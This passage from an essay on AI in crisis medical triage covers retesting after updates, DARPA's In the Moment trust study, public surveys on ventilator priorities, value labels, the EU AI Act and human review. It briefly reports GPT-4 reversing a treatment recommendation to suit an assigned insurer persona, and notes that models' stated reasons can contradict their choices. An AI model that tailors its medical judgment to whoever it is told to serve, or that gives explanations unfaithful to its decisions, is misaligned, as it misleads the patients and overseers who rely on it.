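Changes to the surrounding software can also affect a model's recommendations. Gibson and colleagues added the same fact about a patient in two ways, either with the model's earlier recommendation still in the conversation or in a fresh conversation. The effect of the added fact differed significantly between the two in 16 of 32 combinations of model and fact. A hospital should therefore repeat its tests if it changes the prompt, the reasoning setting, the conversation format or the company that hosts the model.

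After each update, the tester should rerun a fixed set of cases and compare the new answers with the old ones one by one, since the total score can stay the same while individual decisions change. If an update alters 1 percent of decisions, a set of 300 cases has a 95 percent chance of including at least one altered decision. The tester also needs some new cases, because developers may have trained the model on published tests, and staff may have adjusted the prompt until the model passed the old cases. The hospital needs to keep the old version available until the new one passes, so that it can switch back if the new one fails.

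## Deciding who sets the principle and when to rely on the system

A model can pass all these tests and still follow a principle that nobody had the authority to choose. DARPA's In the Moment programme and crisis standards of care suggest different answers to whose priorities a triage system should follow. In the Moment matches the system to an individual expert, while crisis standards apply one public rule to every patient.

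### One trusted expert or one public rule

One argument for matching a system to an individual expert is speed. An experienced medic can't assess hundreds of casualties at once, but a system that shared the medic's priorities could apply them to many more people. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, gives this reason for the laboratory's trials. Matching also makes the system more predictable to the medic who uses it and identifies a person who can be asked to defend the priorities.

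The case for a public rule starts with patients, who don't choose their clinician in an emergency and know nothing about that clinician's attitude to risk or merit. But they can read a published rule, and groups such as Disability Rights Washington can object to it before anyone uses it.

Matching individual clinicians also makes treatment depend on who is on duty. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* describes a young woman in hospital with heart complications from anorexia who refuses food supplements. Asked whether to feed her by tube against her will, 47 percent of clinicians put her autonomy first and 53 percent put preventing harm first. Suppose a hospital matched its system to the clinician on each shift, and each clinician acted on that priority. For two identical patients who arrive on different shifts:

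- chance of opposite decisions = 2 × 0.47 × 0.53 = 0.50

This case does not involve scarcity, but the same arithmetic would apply to a ventilator if clinicians were split over who should get it.

Care already varies between doctors, which a defender of matching could cite in its favor. But a hospital that installs a triage system could remove much of this variation, and matching would preserve it. The variation is also not a fair lottery, because the odds depend on the staff roster, and a family that knew the roster could try to exploit it. The better argument against a single rule is that a mistake in it would affect every patient, which is a reason to make the rule easy to revise.

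Matching a system to an individual is much easier to justify when that individual is the patient. McVay and colleagues list a "patient advocate" tool as a possible use of their methods, which would bring a patient's lifestyle and treatment priorities into medical decisions. People generally have the right to make risky choices about their own care, but neither they nor the doctor who happens to be on shift has a similar right to decide whether a stranger gets the last ventilator.

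### What the trust study measured

*DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. The programme set out to test whether people delegate more readily to a system that shares their priorities.

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, most of them combat medics, and report results for 64. They first assessed each participant's own triage tendencies. Each participant then saw decisions from an AI matched to those tendencies, a baseline AI and a deliberately mismatched one, and rated how much they trusted each decision-maker. The study did not treat any single target as right for everyone.

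Trust rose with alignment, with a correlation of 0.22 when the systems varied on one attribute and 0.23 when they varied on several. Both correlations were statistically significant, but squaring them shows that alignment accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in trust between participants.

The delegation result looks stronger, although participants had to delegate to one of the two systems. They chose the aligned system over the baseline 85 percent of the time. This shows which system they preferred, but it is little evidence of how many medics would delegate if they could make the decision themselves.

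A like-minded user's trust is also poor evidence that a decision is fair to patients. These results suggest that a medic with a high affiliation focus would trust a system more if it treated the medic's own unit first. A soldier from another unit with the same wound would have good reason to object. To test fairness, researchers would need to ask people who could be any of the casualties, or change only a casualty's unit and see whether the priority changes.

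The UK trials, held in October 2025 at two military sites, took a similar approach. Dstl assessed medics in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality, on attributes that included merit, affiliation, and patients' potential quality and length of life. The medics then reviewed decisions by a "medic" who was either aligned or misaligned with them, and said whether they would delegate to that medic. Dstl told them only afterwards that it was an AI. This design keeps attitudes to AI from distorting the comparison, but it can't show whether the same people would delegate to a system they knew was an AI.

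### Criticism of the programme

The programme was controversial from the start. The Washington Post reported that it had raised "red flags" among some experts and ethicists, according to a summary reproduced in Lifeboat Foundation's *The military wants AI to replace human decision-making in battle* (2022). Journal of Cyber Policy's *From WaPo* quotes an extract from the same article giving DARPA's argument that removing human biases from these decisions might save lives.

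That argument is in tension with the programme's method. A system matched to a particular medic may be free of fatigue and panic, but it will reproduce the medic's bias towards their own unit if that is one of the attributes it copies. DARPA could answer that it chooses trusted experts, but someone would then have to decide which experts deserve trust, and on what grounds. Setting a public rule raises the same problem of who has the authority to decide.

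DARPA also had specialists in the ethical, legal and social implications of technology advise its researchers throughout the programme. Some of these specialists appear in DARPA's *When Should Machines Decide?* (2024), a podcast episode about when a person would delegate life-or-death decisions to AI and whether the AI needs to share that person's morals. Such advice can improve the research, but it does not give casualties a say in the priorities.

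Another concern is over-reliance, which Matt Turek, the programme's first manager, acknowledges in *AI is making its way into decision-making in battle*. He says that tools based on machine learning seem more competent and have a wider scope than earlier ones, so people may hand more decisions to them. If alignment also increases trust, a hospital would need to check that the extra trust is deserved.

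### What the public would prioritise

If the principle should be public, one way to choose it is to ask the public. *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?* (Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2022) reports two UK surveys with samples meant to match the population by age and gender. In June 2020, 525 people were asked to name features that doctors should and should not consider. Age was the feature they most often said doctors should consider (81 percent), followed by general health (73 percent) and prospect of recovery (72 percent). The instructions had used age as an example, which may have inflated its share. Race was the feature they most often said doctors should not consider (56 percent).

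Later that year, the researchers asked 505 other people to rate 30 features from −3 (counts strongly against the patient getting the ventilator) to +3 (counts strongly in favour). The table shows some of the average ratings alongside the allocation principles they relate to.

| The patient... | Average rating | Related principle |
|---|---|---|
| will die very soon without a ventilator | +2.02 | Sickest first |
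| has waited a long time | +1.66 | First come, first served |
| is a health worker infected by COVID-19 patients | +1.44 | Social usefulness |
| is expected to live a long time after treatment | +1.30 | Most life-years |
| has several dependents | +1.06 | Benefit to other people |
| is older | +0.47 | The reverse of youngest first |
| has a lower chance of survival even with treatment | −0.21 | Most lives |
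| committed a violent crime in the past | −0.65 | Moral desert |

No single principle fits these answers. Two of the most popular considerations, urgency and waiting time, belong to the two principles that Persad and colleagues consider flawed. Only 51 percent supported the central idea of most hospital protocols, that a low chance of survival should count against a patient. Another 28 percent thought it should count in the patient's favour, perhaps because they saw such a patient as worse off.

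It would be a mistake for developers to use the averages as points, because participants rated each feature separately and never had to say how many lives they would give up for it. Among the four ventilator patients, C will die without the machine (+2.02), is less likely than B to survive with it (−0.21) and has more years ahead than B (+1.30), for a total of 3.11. B gets 0.47 for being older. C would rank well above B, although treating B saves 0.60 expected lives and treating C saves 0.40.

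Community deliberation gives people time to consider such trade-offs. *Scarce Resource Allocation During Disasters* (Biddison, Gwon and colleagues, 2018) describes 15 half-day forums in Maryland with 324 participants. Some forums were for the general public and others for health and disaster professionals. Trained facilitators led small groups through six ethical principles, and participants completed surveys before and after. They preferred to prioritize short-term and long-term survival, but did not want these to be the only factors.

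The participants' most important disagreement with expert guidance was over withholding a ventilator versus withdrawing one. In the UK survey, 52 percent thought that already being on the only ventilator should count in a patient's favour. This view could conflict with New York's protocol, which gives no such advantage to a patient who fails its reassessment.

The Maryland forums were meant to inform a statewide framework. In *Too Many Patients*, Biddison, Faden and colleagues (2018) built that framework on a basic score, with modifications for specific considerations. Another state might have arrived at a different framework. In *Influence of Community and Culture in the Ethical Allocation*, Schoch-Spana, Brunson and colleagues (2020) studied deliberation in Central Texas and found that participants there spoke more readily of family as a central consideration.

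Public preferences can help a state choose between defensible rules, such as counting lives or counting years. Officials can also use them to anticipate resistance to a rule, which matters when the rule depends on public cooperation. But majority support doesn't make an unfair rule fair. Some of the public would support giving patients with criminal records lower priority, yet the Institute of Medicine excludes social worth from these decisions. Discrimination law also protects disabled patients, whatever a survey finds. Chan and colleagues decline to draw moral conclusions directly from public opinion, and they note that their second survey took place during a lull in UK cases, when participants may have found it hard to imagine a real shortage.

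### Recording and labelling values

Isaac Kohane, the physician who tested three chatbots on pairs of patients, wants much more evidence of this kind. *The Human Values Project* (Kohane, 2025) proposes an international effort to record how people make clinical decisions and how they think such decisions should be made. The effort would include lay people and professionals from many backgrounds. Triage is the paper's motivating example.

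Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) reports that GPT-4 recommended growth hormone for a short boy when told to answer as a children's hormone specialist, but gave a scientific rationale for refusing it when told to answer as an insurer's representative. The case shows why Kohane considers the issue urgent. He plans to compare models' decisions with those made in places such as rural India and cities in China and the United States, and thinks developers should adjust models to local values.

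Adjusting the principle locally could reflect disagreements between communities, but it would make a patient's care depend on the hospital, much as it can depend on which clinician is on duty. Two patients a few miles apart might have different chances of getting a ventilator because their hospitals surveyed different people. Crisis standards that cover a whole state help avoid such differences, which may be partly why most are statewide. A record of local values would be more useful to the body that writes the state's rule than to each hospital's software team.

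Kohane also led a 2026 *NEJM AI* paper, *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI*, according to the Consortium on Law and Values' *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* The paper proposes a "Values In the Model" label for clinical tools. As *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* explains, developers would disclose any viewpoint they deliberately built in, such as a preference for cutting costs. Testers would add results from a library of cases in which values conflict, showing how closely the tool agrees with groups such as patients, clinicians and insurers. A separate logging system would record how the tool behaves in use.

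Basu (2026) noted in *The Value Sensitivity Gap* that no empirical data existed to fill in such a label when the idea appeared. A label could now report value profiles like those Chandak and colleagues measured, but it might be unreliable, since half of the models' top values changed when other physicians rated the options.

For triage, a label such as "prioritises justice" would be nearly useless, because a lottery and a preference for the sickest could both be described that way. A more informative label would give the hospital's exact rule, the facts the rule excludes, how it handles ties, and the model version tested. It could also list the system's choices in a few standard cases, and readers would learn more from these than from a list of values. For example, the label could show that the system gives the ventilator to B, but to D if B's gain in survival falls to 0.30.

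### Emergency triage under the EU AI Act

The European Union regulates these systems directly. Its AI Act puts the strictest duties short of a ban on "high-risk" systems, and Annex III of the Act lists emergency patient triage among the high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples:

| System | Treatment in the draft guidelines |
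|---|---|
| Ranks patients in an emergency department, without diagnosing them | High-risk |
| Chatbot that judges the urgency of mental health crises | High-risk |
| Shows rescuers where casualties are and their body temperature, without ranking them | Exempt |
| Estimates healing time to manage hospital beds | Not covered by the triage category |

The bed-management example depends on what the tool is for. A hospital that used the same estimates to decide who gets a ventilator would be using them for triage, and could no longer rely on that example. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, so it would not apply to a battlefield version of In the Moment, but it could apply to a civilian one.

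Adding a clinician who approves each decision does not change the classification. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) explains that human oversight is one of the duties on high-risk systems, along with data governance, technical documentation and registration. None of these duties determines which patient should come first. A hospital could use either a lottery or a most-lives rule and still comply, as long as the system worked as intended and did not discriminate.

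Most of the duties do not apply yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the date for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date is August 2028, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Many triage tools could count as medical devices too. Osborne Clarke reads the draft as applying both sets of rules to them, although some of its wording reserves the Annex III route for triage systems that are not medical devices.

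### Explanations and appeals

That uncertainty affects patients' rights as well as deadlines. The European Commission's *Article 86* entitles a person to a clear explanation of how a high-risk system contributed to a decision that significantly harmed them, but not to have the decision changed. The article applies only to systems listed in Annex III, so a tool that counted solely as a medical device might not be covered.

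An explanation next week is of no use to a patient who needs a ventilator tonight, so the hospital would have to produce the record at the time of the decision. The record would include the facts used, the survival estimates, the clause that decided the case and any random draw. A rationale written by the model would not be enough, because models' stated reasons can contradict their choices.

White and Lo have good reason to limit first appeals to scoring and tie-breaking errors, though the limit seems harsh. A triage committee can check within an hour whether staff entered the wrong platelet count. But if the committee dropped the rule of saving the most lives for one family, another patient would lose the ventilator under a rule nobody had announced. Objections to the rule itself should go to the body that adopted it, which can change it for everyone.

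When an AI system estimates a patient's chance of survival, an error in that estimate should also be grounds for appeal. Otherwise the patient could challenge a mistyped number but not the model's error in interpreting the whole record.

### Whether human review corrects mistakes

Clinicians who review a triage system's recommendations may not catch its errors. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that human supervision of autonomous weapons becomes rubber-stamping because operators are short of time and people tend to defer to machines. Triage teams usually have longer than weapons operators. White and Lo's policy allows about 90 minutes, though a team with dozens of patients would have much less time for each. The weapons argument is therefore a reason for hospitals to be cautious, but it doesn't show how often clinicians miss a triage system's errors.

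Reviewers can also introduce errors by overruling correct decisions. If *e* is the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of its correct decisions that they wrongly change, then:

- error rate after review = *e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*

| System's error rate | Errors corrected | Correct decisions wrongly changed | Error rate after review |
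|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 1% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 60% | 4% | 5.8% |
| 1% | 60% | 1% | 1.4% |

These figures are invented, but they show that the same reviewers can improve a mediocre system and make a good one worse. A hospital can test its own reviewers by planting known errors among drill cases. The reviewers should record their own choice before they see the system's, so that the hospital can tell agreement from deference.

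Whether the system follows an individual's priorities or a public rule also affects human review. A reviewer whose own priorities the system was modeled on will tend to agree with it, including when both are biased in the same way. A public rule gives the reviewer something other than personal judgment to check the decision against.

### Use in a real shortage

Kohane wrote in 2025 that AI models were already in use for medical triage. This refers to ordinary triage, where patients wait, and the paper does not describe a system that allocated ventilators under crisis standards. The Petrie-Flom Center (2021), a health law centre at Harvard, described AI as under study for emergency care during COVID-19. US hospitals had few opportunities to go further because they generally had not activated their crisis protocols. The In the Moment trials used simulated casualties. Hospitals therefore have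 no documented case to learn from, and a medic's willingness to delegate in a simulation is a poor substitute, though an unreported use somewhere remains possible.
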